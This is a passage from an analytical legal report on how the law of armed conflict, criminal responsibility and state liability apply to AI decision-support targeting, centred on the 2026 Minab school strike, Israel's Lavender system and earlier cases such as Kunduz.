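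| 57(2)(a) | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military | Customary |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive | Customary |
| 51(5)(b) | Refrain from an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated | Customary |

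Rona (2026) writes in *The Iranian School Strike* that the United States does not dispute that the duty to take precautions is customary law. Rona also cites the Hague Regulations of 1907, a treaty that the United States has joined. Article 27 requires "all necessary steps" in a bombardment to spare buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity. It doesn't mention schools, but Rona thinks it can reasonably cover them.

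An attacker must first verify that the target is military, and must treat it as civilian if too much doubt remains. The attacker weighs civilian harm against military advantage, the proportionality test, only after concluding that the target is military. Rona considers proportionality irrelevant to Minab, because planners who mistook the school for a naval building saw no civilian harm to weigh.

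A United Nations fact-finding mission made a similar distinction between two American strikes on 28 February, according to Rona's *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* in Lawfare. It found the strike on a school in Minab indiscriminate because the attackers recklessly failed to verify the target. It found the strike on a sports complex in Lamerd disproportionate because the missile used scatters fragments over a wide area. More checking of the target file might have saved the school, but protecting the people at Lamerd required a different weapon.

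An attack can break the rule on excessive harm even if it stays within an army's own limit on civilian deaths, such as the 15 or 20 that Israeli officers reportedly accepted for each junior militant. The law requires commanders to weigh the expected civilian deaths against the military advantage of the particular attack, and killing one junior militant who is asleep at home may bring very little advantage.

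Article 58 also requires defenders to do what is feasible to keep civilians away from military objectives. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, notes that the school was rather close to the Revolutionary Guards' base and that Iran could have put it somewhere safer. Under the protocol, however, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians, including the duty to take precautions.

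### How much doubt is enough

Few governments read "in case of doubt" to mean any doubt at all. Under that reading, armies could hardly attack anyone out of uniform. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it doesn't override a commander's duty to protect his or her own troops. The ICRC's study of customary law calls for a careful assessment of whether there are enough indications to justify an attack, and says that an attacker can't simply target anyone who looks dubious.

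The United States objected to the presumption itself. In its 1992 report to Congress on the Gulf War, the Pentagon argued that Article 52(3) did not reflect customary law and that it shifted the burden of determining a building's use from the defender, who knows it, to the attacker, who often doesn't. The first edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, published in 2015, denied that customary law presumed people or objects to be civilian. It warned that such a presumption could demand more certainty than war allows and could encourage fighters to hide among civilians.

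In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed that part of the manual. Under the revised text, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. They must make that judgement in good faith.

Suppose analysts put the chance that a man is a fighter at 70%. If any doubt triggers the presumption, nobody may attack him. Under the British reading, the answer depends on whether a 30% chance that he is a civilian counts as substantial, and most people would probably say it does. Under the 2015 manual, the commander had no presumption to overcome and decided on the evidence. Under the 2023 text, the commander starts by presuming that the man is protected and needs information to the contrary. The manual gives no figure, so it is still unclear whether 70% is enough.

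The 2023 change therefore clarified a commander's starting point more than the strength of evidence required. This is still useful when software is involved, because a blank field for a building's current use or an unanswered question about who lives there now counts against an attack. Under the older text, an officer could more easily have filled both gaps with a best guess.

Requiring the same percentage of certainty for every attack would probably be a mistake. Soldiers who see a man raise what looks like a rifle may have two seconds to decide, and waiting could kill them. Officers planning to bomb a suspected militant's home next week can usually wait for another picture, so it makes sense to require much more certainty from them. Most AI target nominations also allow time to wait. Waiting has a risk too, since a militant may organise an attack in the meantime. That risk can justify accepting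 less certainty about a senior commander whom an army has sought for months, but it is a weak reason to bomb thousands of junior members on thin evidence.

### The reasonable commander

Courts judge an attacker on what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. The principle goes back at least to 1948, when an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted General Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. The Soviet advance he feared never came, but the judges assessed his decision on the situation as it had appeared to him. In 2003, in a case about the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that nobody may attack a person when it isn't reasonable to believe, on the available information, that the person is a combatant.

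The test has to be objective because of automation bias. If only the commander's actual state of mind mattered, a commander who accepted every recommendation would never be in doubt, so the presumption of civilian status would never apply. That commander would also have a better defence than one who had questioned the recommendations. A reasonable commander must make reasonable use of the available information, including information the software doesn't display.

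It is harder to say how far a commander can rely on information from others. In Just Security's *In Response to the Letter by International Law Experts*, former senior law-of-war advisers to the US Army quote the Red Cross commentary on the protocol, which accepts that people who plan long-range attacks rely on information from others and "cannot be expected to have personal knowledge of the objective". They argue that no staff can guarantee every intelligence assessment in a large war. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), Natali Gbele cites the same part of the commentary for the point that commanders remain responsible for assessing how reliable the information is.

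Both are right about the passage. It also requires planners who have even slight doubt to ask for more information and, if necessary, order further reconnaissance. Together with the British declaration, this sets two thresholds: planners must check again if they have even a small doubt and another check is feasible, and they must not attack if substantial doubt remains after the checks. An officer can therefore break the law by ignoring a doubt that would have been too small, by itself, to make the target civilian.

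### Relying on a score

The protocol does not prohibit a commander from using a software score as evidence. Armies have always acted on probabilities, and an informant's tip may be less reliable than a good classifier. But a score means little unless the commander knows which population the software was searching.

In the earlier example, 3% of the group were fighters and the software wrongly flagged 1% of civilians, so a flagged person had about a 74% chance of being a fighter. If the army uses the same software on a group in which 30% are fighters, that chance rises to about 97%. A commander could reasonably rely far more on a flag from the second group, but the screen might show identical flags for both, and the commander would then have to be told which group a flag came from.

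A second source can change the decision in either direction. Suppose an independent source correctly identifies 80% of fighters and mistakes 5% of civilians for fighters. If it identifies the man with a 74% chance of being a fighter as one, that chance rises to about 98%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 37%, and he is more likely to be a civilian. A commander who could consult this source but attacks without doing so would struggle to show that they did everything feasible to verify the target.

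Rechecking the score, by contrast, adds nothing, and confirming only that a flagged person is male, as one Israeli officer described, adds very little.

Scores create a further problem when officers apply them to a whole list. Suppose each of 100 people has a 90% chance of being a fighter and the errors are independent. Each attack might look reasonable on its own, but the chance that all 100 are fighters is about 0.003%. Whoever approves the list can therefore be practically certain that it includes civilians, and should expect about ten. Each attack is assessed separately under the law, and it is unclear how this knowledge affects the assessment. But the law also applies to those who plan attacks, as well as those who carry them out. An officer who sets the threshold for the whole list is planning all 100 attacks and, unlike the person who sees one file, can require a second source for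 every name.

### Whether the reviewer must know the error rate

No article requires a reviewer to know the software's error rate, but Gbele comes close to deriving such a duty from Article 57. Gbele argues that if commanders use AI to identify targets, verifying a target includes assessing the reliability of the system that processed the intelligence. On this view, a person's approval isn't enough if opaque or poorly tested software determines what that person sees. Gbele places the duty to assess reliability either in the rule on verifying targets or in the neighbouring rule on choosing the means and methods of an attack.

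The law has never required an error rate for human analysts, and hardly any army could supply one. This is one objection to requiring an error rate for software. But officers learn which analysts and informants have been wrong before and can question them, while a reviewer can't question a score in the same way. Software is also much easier to test, since an army can run it on thousands of past cases with known answers. What is feasible depends partly on an army's technical means, so a test that was impossible for a network of informants may be feasible for a classifier.

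A reviewer needs to know what the system was trained to recognise, whether anyone has tested it in this place and on this kind of target, and which records it used. Expecting every reviewer to know its error rate would be excessive, and the figure can mislead if a system tested in a desert is used in a jungle. But someone in the targeting chain must know how often the system is wrong and turn that into a working rule, such as never nominating a home as a target on a score alone. If nobody has measured the errors, reviewers should treat the output as a lead for an investigation, not as evidence of civilian or military status.

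### When a further check is feasible

The Red Cross commentary takes "feasible" to mean what is practicable or possible at the time and in the circumstances, as Gbele explains. Both military and humanitarian considerations count. The time available is one of the circumstances, so it is hard to say how the standard applies when an armed force has chosen to leave itself very little time.

A reviewer with two minutes for each file can't feasibly get a new satellite image. But Article 57 applies to the people who plan an attack, and its first paragraph requires constant care throughout military operations. The people who decided to strike 1,000 targets in a day also decided how long each review could last. If an army's obligations depended only on what the last reviewer had time to do, it could reduce them by increasing the workload. Rona calls the large number of targets at the start of the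 war with Iran a strategic choice that added to the shock of the attack and to the pressure on the people checking the targets.

A fast opening attack can still be legitimate if the targets include missile launchers that could move or fire within hours. That reason doesn't apply to buildings. An army could hit the mobile targets on the first day and hold back any fixed site whose record is old, or start rechecking those sites before the war. Delaying a strike on a building also carries a risk, since the people and equipment inside can disperse once the bombing starts. Planners may consider that risk, but they have to assess it for each site rather than assume it for all 1,000.

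Quick checks are feasible at almost any speed. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic, cited by Gbele, argues that since journalists identified the Minab school from public sources, military staff could surely have done so too. If an army has software that can search those sources automatically, failing to use it is harder to excuse. AI can therefore raise the standard of care, though the faster pace it allows also makes that standard harder to meet.

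The feasibility requirement also applies to an army's whole system of checks. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign said that commanders must set up an effective system to gather and evaluate information about targets, and must direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify them. This supports Gbele's argument that the duty starts well before the final approval. Lawfare has similarly argued that failing to update no-strike lists could violate the law.

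The same committee wrote that a few failures don't necessarily mean that precautions were inadequate if they have worked in a very high percentage of cases. The United States could use this defence for its 13,000 targets in Iran, but to be convincing it would have to show how often its checks worked. The defence is also weaker if the failures share a cause that staff already knew about, such as old records. Twenty strikes on converted buildings would suggest that nobody had fixed a known fault, while the same number of unrelated accidents in 13,000 strikes could be bad luck.

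### Whether Article 36 covers advisory software

Article 36 of the protocol requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use would break the law in some or all circumstances. The article plainly covers new missiles and autonomous drones, but whether it covers software that only gives advice is disputed.

On the narrow view, such software doesn't need a weapons review because it doesn't itself injure anyone. States don't review maps, binoculars or spreadsheets as weapons, and a target database resembles a map more than a bomb. The protocol also treats weapons separately from the intelligence that guides them, since Article 57 has its own rule on verification.

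The broader view looks at what the software does in practice. A program that draws up the target list, picks the weapon and proposes the direction of attack does far more than a map. If an army routinely bombs people because a classifier has scored them, the scoring is arguably part of its method of warfare, regardless of who launches the strikes. The broader view is better for systems like this, because otherwise an army could avoid the review simply by adding an approval button to a weapon that would have required it. The review shouldn't extend to every program in a headquarters. A sensible rule would be to review software that nominates targets or recommends how to attack them.

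The United States is not a party to the protocol, but Pentagon policy has required legal reviews of new weapons since the 1970s. Extending these reviews to Maven would be of limited help. A lawyer could ask whether the developers had tested it on civilian objects and whether users could see how old a record was. The military would need to repeat the review when it replaced the language model or used the system in a new country. A general review of the software would not have revealed that one entry for a building in Minab was false.

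Völkerrechtsblog notes that Article 57 refers to the means and methods of an attack, while Article 36 refers to those of warfare, so Article 57 applies to the verification needed for a specific targeting decision. An attacker therefore has to take precautions each time advisory software contributes to a strike, even on the narrowest reading of Article 36.

### The law applied to Minab

The published analyses of the school strike start from much the same facts: a deliberate attack on a building that was wrongly identified as military in old intelligence. They differ on which rule this breaks, and some former officials think it is too early to say that it breaks any.

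| Source | Distinction | Precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails* | Breached on its face, though the American standard excuses a reasonable mistake | Breached, as a separate violation |
| Rona | Probably not breached if the mistake was in good faith | Almost certainly breached |
| Former Army advisers in Just Security | Depends on whether the mistake was reasonable | Too early to say |
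| UN mission, as described in Lawfare | An indiscriminate attack | A reckless failure to verify |

Orenstein and Rona disagree about whether the rule of distinction concerns the facts or the attacker's belief. Orenstein holds that the target must actually be a military objective, and that a sincere but negligent belief doesn't make the attack lawful afterwards. Rona reads the rule as forbidding attacks deliberately directed at civilians, so an honest mistake doesn't violate it. Suppose the commander had ordered a fresh image, consulted public maps and asked a second agency, and all three had been wrong. Orenstein would still find that the United States had violated the rule, though perhaps nobody would be to blame, whereas Rona would find no violation.

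The difference matters less in the actual case. Orenstein says the American approach accepts a good-faith belief only if it is reasonable, and a belief isn't reasonable if its holder skipped an easy check. Both analyses therefore depend on precautions, and they agree about those. Rona says that a visual inspection would have revealed the signs of a school and might have shown children with backpacks. Orenstein stresses that this was a fixed site in an area the United States could observe, and adds that American doctrine requires current data and a review of all sources, so targeting officers may not simply accept a label already in a database. Human Rights Watch (2026) reached the same conclusion in March, when it said the strike "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

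The former Army advisers were replying to a letter of 2 April in which more than 100 American experts in international law called the strike a likely violation. They object that the letter never explained why the planners or the commander should have distrusted the intelligence. They do not defend the strike, and they accept that relying on the intelligence may have been unreasonable, but they want an investigation first. In *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, Trumbull (2026) makes the related point that this law is unsuited to giving the public the legal clarity it wants immediately after civilians die.

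That criticism was fair in April, but it has been much weaker since July, when CNN reported that commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. The advisers had found no reason for distrust, and such a warning is one. Nobody could have learned from it that the building was a school, so it didn't by itself require the military to presume that the site was civilian. But it raised at least a slight doubt, and according to the commentary the advisers quote, a slight doubt calls for more information. If nearly every file carried the same warning, commanders may have learned to ignore it, though that would be a better explanation for their decision than an excuse.

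The case for a breach of the duty to verify is therefore strong, though the evidence still comes mostly from unnamed officials. The UN mission's finding that the attack was indiscriminate is more contestable. Rona wrote in March that the term normally applies when an attacker is indifferent to what the weapon will hit, but the missile at Minab apparently hit the building its planners had chosen. In September, Rona wrote in Lawfare that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the investigators called American forces reckless. Recklessness depends on what someone knew, so proving it requires more than an old database entry.

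AI doesn't change which duties applied at Minab, but it affects who could have met them. Orenstein divides responsibility for verification among Central Command's targeting officers, its lawyers and the approving commander, and describes the failure as systemic, since the lawyers would have worked from the same false label. Orenstein argues that if Maven took in old target codes without a step to verify them, it may have made an existing error look like the result of analysis. Rona is more critical of the technology and thinks staff might have concentrated on what they could physically see if they hadn't had AI conclusions. That is possible, but analysts working without AI examined the site before the war and didn't change the entry.

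In *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) re-examined the available evidence in November to determine whether the strike violated the law. They considered American accountability separately, in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*. Orenstein also separates these questions, because an attack can be unlawful even if no individual committed a crime.

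Orenstein describes three strikes and asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first. If staff saw signs of a school in the pictures and had time to stop a later missile, the duty to cancel an attack under Article 57(2)(b) required them to stop it. If they had programmed all the missiles in advance and nobody was watching, the error may never have become apparent to anyone who could act on it. The lawfulness of the later strikes would then depend on the earlier decision to fire repeatedly at a site whose file was old, with no opportunity to look again.

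## When an individual can be held criminally responsible

An attack can be unlawful without anyone being guilty of a crime. A state breaks the law of war if its forces don't do what is feasible to verify a target, but to convict someone, a criminal court also has to establish what that person knew or intended. When the work of targeting is divided among software and dozens of people, each person may know too little to be guilty. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when nobody can fairly or legally be held responsible for the harm.

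### The responsibility-gap argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of the argument in a 2007 article, "Killer Robots", about weapons that choose their own targets. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An army may fight only in ways that leave somebody answerable for wrongful deaths.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon makes choices that its makers and users can neither control nor predict.
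3. It is unfair to blame people for what they could neither control nor predict, which rules out the programmer and the commander.
4. Blaming the machine is pointless, because nobody can punish it.
5. Nobody is therefore answerable, and armies shouldn't use such weapons.

The third step of the argument doesn't seem to apply to decision support systems, since a person approves each strike. To extend the argument to them, its supporters have to show that a person can approve a strike while having very little control over it. An officer with 20 seconds for each file can't see which phone calls produced a score or query the software about them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, writing about aircraft and self-driving cars, calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for a system that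 other people designed and controlled. On this view, an officer who approves a strike could be wrongly blamed for the deaths.

The usual reply is that whoever approves a strike remains responsible for it. Commanders have always acted on advice they couldn't fully check, such as an informant's tip, and they could refuse to act on it. An officer who spends 20 seconds reviewing a target may not know how the software works, but does know that 20 seconds is too short to check much.

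This reply is convincing if the officer knows that the check was inadequate, but much weaker if the officer sees the label "naval facility", three earlier approvals and no warning. Even a successful reply shows only that the officer is to blame, and most war crimes require more than blameworthy carelessness.

### Intent, knowledge and honest mistakes

Article 8 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), lists war crimes. One is intentionally directing an attack at civilians or civilian objects. Another is intentionally launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm that is clearly excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage.

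Article 30 generally requires intent and knowledge. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have interpreted that phrase to mean virtual certainty, so foreseeing a risk isn't enough. Under Article 32, a mistake about the facts defeats a charge if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge.

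A mistake about the target doesn't have to be reasonable to rule out intent. An officer who sincerely believes that a school is a naval building doesn't intend to attack a school, even if a two-minute search would have revealed the truth. Automation bias can therefore be a complete defence to a charge of intentionally attacking the school, although it doesn't excuse the failure to verify the target. Judges can still infer knowledge from the circumstances, and they may not believe an officer who avoided opening a file.

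Software may make the crime of excessive harm easier to prove. If the file for a strike on one junior militant includes an estimate of 20 civilian deaths, the officer who approved the strike can hardly deny expecting them. The dispute is then whether 20 deaths were clearly excessive and whether the officer knew they were.

The ICC can investigate crimes in Gaza because Palestine joined the court in 2015. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member, so the court can't normally try anyone for Minab.

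### Whether recklessness is enough

Recklessness means consciously taking a substantial and unjustified risk, whereas negligence means failing to notice a risk one should have noticed. Suppose a commander knows that one in 20 old database entries describes a building that is now civilian. A 5% risk of error may be justified if the target is a missile launcher about to fire, but it is much harder to justify for a fixed building that staff could recheck in ten minutes.

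Recklessness is not enough to convict someone at the ICC of attacking civilians or civilian objects, but it may be enough under customary law. *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) sets out the evidence. The Red Cross study of customary law defines war crimes as requiring wilful conduct, which it interprets as intentional or reckless. In its 2003 Sarajevo judgment, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a "perpetrator who recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully". William Fenrick, a former prosecutor there, described the standard more strictly, as "a high degree of recklessness". Many European legal systems also treat consciously accepting a risk as a form of intent.

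Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, questions whether the tribunals' decisions support such a general rule. The Sarajevo case is an imperfect precedent for a targeting error because it concerned a campaign against civilians that lasted almost two years.

American military law is narrower because, according to Kumar, "willfully" generally means deliberately. The military's criminal code also contains no specific war crimes, so prosecutors have to use ordinary offences such as murder or involuntary manslaughter. Kumar quotes Cox, who compares doing this in targeting cases to "forcing a square peg through a round hole". The code also punishes negligent dereliction of duty, a much less serious offence. The narrow American definition wouldn't protect anyone from a foreign or international court that accepted recklessness as sufficient.

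### The five candidates

The table shows what a prosecutor would have to prove about each person under the Rome Statute.

| Person | Required state of mind | Effect of an honest mistake | Is recklessness enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Knew the target was civilian and intended the attack | Defeats the charge | Not at the ICC, possibly under customary law |
| Approving officer | Same | Same | Same |
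| Commander who set the pace | Same for planning the attack. As a superior, knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes (Article 28) | If everyone below was honestly mistaken, there is no crime to answer for | For subordinates' crimes, negligence is enough |
| Civilian official who cut the checks | Knew of subordinates' crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them (Article 28) | Same as for the commander | For subordinates' crimes, something close to it is |
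| Developer | Usually, helped for the purpose of facilitating the crime (Article 25) | Defeats the charge | No |

An analyst's best defence is usually that the official record was wrong. Someone who relied on the database's description of the Minab school held a false belief that excludes the intent to attack a school. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo explains that a failure to take precautions isn't itself a war crime, but that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Bo thinks the failures at Minab were so apparent that it would be difficult to argue that the people who chose the target hadn't at least accepted the risk. That goes too far for anyone who saw only the database entry. The playground was obvious in a recent photograph, but a prosecutor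 would have to show that the analyst had looked at one or deliberately avoided looking.

The approving officer is more exposed to prosecution because they could have refused. Under the ICC's standard, however, a known error rate may not be enough to convict. An officer who believes that 90% of the men on Lavender's list are fighters isn't virtually certain that any particular man is a civilian. If recklessness were enough, the prosecutor could ask why the officer accepted a one-in-ten risk when another check was available.

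Well-designed software could make this officer easier to convict. Bo says that targeting platforms include functions that flag the age of data and prompt users to verify it. If an officer dismissed such a warning, a log of the dismissal would be direct evidence that the officer knew of a risk. Without a log, investigators could face serious difficulty because it is hard to explain how the software reached its output.

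The commander's decision about pace affects every file. *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, a Norwegian Refugee Council report (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), warns that AI can generate potential targets faster than people can accurately validate them. Like an officer who approves a long list of suspects, a commander who orders 1,000 strikes knowing that 1% of the files are wrong is virtually certain that some of the strikes will hit civilians or civilian objects.

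A court would still be unlikely to treat this as an intention to attack civilians, because the same is true of almost any large bombing campaign, with or without AI. The known error rate is better evidence of recklessness, especially if the commander rejected an easy way to reduce the error rate.

Command responsibility sets a lower standard for the commander's own state of mind. Under Article 28, military commanders can be guilty if they should have known that their forces were committing crimes and didn't take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. But somebody under their command must have committed a crime. If the analyst and the approving officer both made honest mistakes, the commander can't be guilty on this basis, even if the pace of work made those mistakes much more likely.

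The same problem protects an official who cuts safeguards against civilian harm. Removing staff who look for civilians makes errors more likely, but an official is liable as a civilian superior only if they knew of crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them. Kumar argues that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts could be further evidence of systemic recklessness, but calls Hegseth's role in the strike an open question. Because the secretary belongs to the military chain of command, a court might hold him to the commander's "should have known" standard, but it would still have to find that his subordinates committed a crime.

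The developer is the hardest to convict, because an engineer who knows that a classifier makes mistakes normally still wants it to find fighters, not to help anyone kill civilians. Conviction would be easier if the developer knew that an army planned to kill rescue workers and deliberately trained the software to find them.

### The UN mission's finding on Minab

On 17 September 2026, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published its finding on the school strike. The mission consists of three lawyers and reports to the UN Human Rights Council. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) quotes the key paragraph, in which the mission says it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States committed a war crime by carrying out an indiscriminate attack that harmed civilians or civilian property.

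Launching an indiscriminate attack is a different crime from intentionally attacking a civilian object. The mission accused Israel of the second crime in March over an air strike on Tehran's Evin prison in June 2025 (Al-Monitor, 2026). At Minab, it found that the school building was "the intended point of impact" (YAC News, *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes*, 2026), but it based its finding of a crime on recklessness about what the building was, rather than on knowledge that it was a school. The Rome Statute has no separate crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, so the finding has to rest on customary law.

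"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a low standard of proof. UN inquiries generally consider it met when reliable and consistent information would lead an ordinarily prudent person to believe that something happened. The ICC uses the same phrase for arrest warrants, but it requires "substantial grounds" to send a case to trial and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The mission's finding is therefore a strong reason for a criminal investigation, but it doesn't establish anyone's guilt. It also names a state, so a criminal case would still need an individual defendant.

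The mission concluded that the United States had acted "wilfully", by which it meant recklessly (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). It said the United States directed the strikes "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" (quoted in AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). The mission considered the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target more than negligence.

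An early version of the Reuters story *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Le Poidevin, 2026) said that the United States had relied on intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site. The corrected version refers instead to the school's proximity to the naval complex. The difference matters because intelligence about a commander would have given the attackers a separate reason to think the building was a military target.

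The weakest part of the finding is its inference that staff who failed to check the record were aware of the risk. Skipping a check is reckless only if they knew the record was unreliable and didn't care, and it may never have occurred to them that it could be wrong. The mission worked from satellite images, videos, weapons analysis and 73 interviews, for a report that also covered Iran's repression of protesters. Such evidence is much better at showing what hit the school than what officers at Central Command were thinking. CNN's report that commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence could supply the missing evidence of awareness if the warnings covered this site and investigators could establish who saw them.

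An Opinio Juris article calls the legal reasoning in the war crimes analysis unconvincing, although it says there is no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict.

A prosecutor would also have to establish separately what each person knew. One analyst recognised the school in 2019, other staff prepared the coordinates in 2026, and commanders reportedly saw warnings about the age of the intelligence. The mission could consider all of this together when it assessed the United States, but a criminal court can't combine one person's knowledge with another's decision to convict either of them.

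The United States didn't answer any of the mission's three letters, and its diplomats in Geneva did not immediately comment on the finding, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. President Trump had said in June that "nobody" purposefully attacked a girls' school, and Hegseth and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said that the United States would not deliberately target one. These statements deny intent, which the mission didn't allege, but they don't address recklessness.

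The military's inquiry may not address recklessness. Kumar describes it as a fact-finding investigation led by a general from outside the chain of command. An unnamed official, already assuming that the strike was a mistake, told NPR that the inquiry would determine "how this mistake happened". Kumar doubts that investigators will consider whether the strike was a war crime.

### The Kunduz hospital strike

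On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières (Doctors Without Borders) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. AI played no part in the strike. The intended target was a building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had reportedly seized.

According to the military's investigation, the coordinates led the aircraft's sensors to an open field, so the crew looked for a nearby building that matched the description and chose the hospital. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off in a hurry and didn't have the list on board. Shortly before firing, the crew sent its headquarters the coordinates of the building it was about to attack, but nobody there realised they were the hospital's.

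The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. The penalties included removal from command, reprimands, counselling and retraining. Nobody faced a criminal trial. According to Kumar, the military accepted that some of its personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but said this was not a war crime because that label is "typically reserved for intentional acts".

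Both Kunduz and Minab involved a protected building that the attackers apparently mistook for a military one. At Kunduz, people identified the building using their sensors, and investigators could question the whole crew. Even so, the case led to only administrative penalties, because criminal responsibility required intent and the work was divided among many people. Kumar describes a similar pattern from the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade to a 2019 strike on Baghuz, Syria, in which inquiries focused on the rules of engagement and did not investigate possible war crimes.

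### How much of the gap comes from AI

Imagining people doing the software's work and making the same mistakes can help separate the effect of AI from older problems. If a clerk had copied the words "naval facility" from the database onto a paper target list, the legal position of almost everyone involved in the Minab strike would be the same. An honest mistake would still defeat a charge of intentionally attacking a school, and the relevant knowledge would still be scattered among several people. On the public evidence, nearly all of the accountability gap at Minab existed in the law before AI.

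If analysts rather than Lavender had marked the 37,000 people, a prosecutor could ask each analyst what he or she had known about a particular man. Some analysts might have been honestly mistaken and others reckless. Software has no state of mind, so when it marks the men, nobody at that stage can be guilty of a reckless identification. The officer who then spends 20 seconds on a name may never make a real judgement about the man either.

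If +972's account is right, the people who chose the threshold and let officers adopt the lists decided to accept an error rate of about 10% when they could have required a second source for every name. Recklessness would therefore be a fairer charge against them than against the officer who had 20 seconds to check each name.

There are still people who could answer for a wrongful strike when AI is used, although Sparrow feared that autonomous weapons would leave no one. AI moves important decisions from individual cases to the choice of thresholds, data and pace, and the people who make those choices know that some civilians will die but not which ones. Investigators can trace these decisions if the military keeps good records. But the ICC would still have difficulty convicting those people, because it generally requires intent or virtual certainty, a limit that long predates the software.

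## What states, armed forces and suppliers answer for

A state can owe reparation for an unlawful attack even if no court could convict anyone of a crime. The International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts legal rules for states, set out the general principles in 2001. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Anything its armed forces do in their official capacity is attributable to it, even when they disobey orders. The 1907 Hague treaty on land warfare, which the United States has joined, also requires a state that breaks the treaty's rules to pay compensation "if the case demands".

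The division of targeting work among many people matters much less under these rules. Everyone who worked on the Minab target acted for the United States, so a claim against the state, unlike a criminal charge, can cover what all of them knew and did. If an officer relies on a wrong score from software, the state answers for that as it would if the officer had relied on a wrong map.

The claim still needs a breach of the law. For Minab, its strength depends mostly on the evidence that nobody made the easy checks.

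Reparation can include money, an apology and guarantees that the wrong won't happen again. An apology requires the state to admit what it did. In late June, President Trump said he hadn't read the Pentagon's report on Minab and added, "I don't think it was us", according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026).

### Why claims rarely reach a court

The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. When Iran sued over the airliner that the American cruiser Vincennes shot down in 1988, it relied on aviation treaties and a 1955 friendship treaty with the United States. The aviation treaties don't cover a strike on a school, and the United States withdrew from the friendship treaty in 2018. South Africa could sue Israel over Gaza because both had joined the Genocide Convention, but in that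 case the court can rule only on genocide, not separately on whether Israel took adequate precautions.

Families who bring their own lawsuits face government immunity. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that one country's courts may not hear claims against another country over its forces' actions in an armed conflict. American law lets people sue the US government for negligence, but excludes claims that arise abroad or from combat in wartime. Israel's law has a similar exclusion for acts of war.

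American judges are also reluctant to examine why the military chose a target. In 1998, American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that officials linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owner said the intelligence was wrong and sued. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because it considered the justification for the attack a political question. If a family from Minab sued and argued that a database was out of date, a court would probably dismiss their case for the same reason.

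Secrecy would be less of an obstacle if a court had jurisdiction. In a 1949 judgment about British warships that hit mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice said that a state may rely more freely on inference when its opponent has exclusive control of the evidence. Judges could therefore draw conclusions from the remaining evidence if a government withheld its targeting logs, but a government faces no legal consequence for withholding them when no court has jurisdiction.

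### Payments without liability

Governments that deny legal liability sometimes pay anyway. The amounts vary enormously.

| American attack | Payment |
|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | $300,000 for each Iranian victim who had earned wages, $150,000 for each who had not |
| Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | $4.5 million for three dead and 27 injured, plus $28 million for the building |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | $6,000 for each death, $3,000 for each injury |
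| Three strikes on Yemen, 2025 | None |

The payments seem to have depended more on the bargaining power of the victims' government than on how bad the mistake was. Iran had a case pending when it settled in 1996, and China had a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, while the Kunduz families had to deal with the military that had bombed them.

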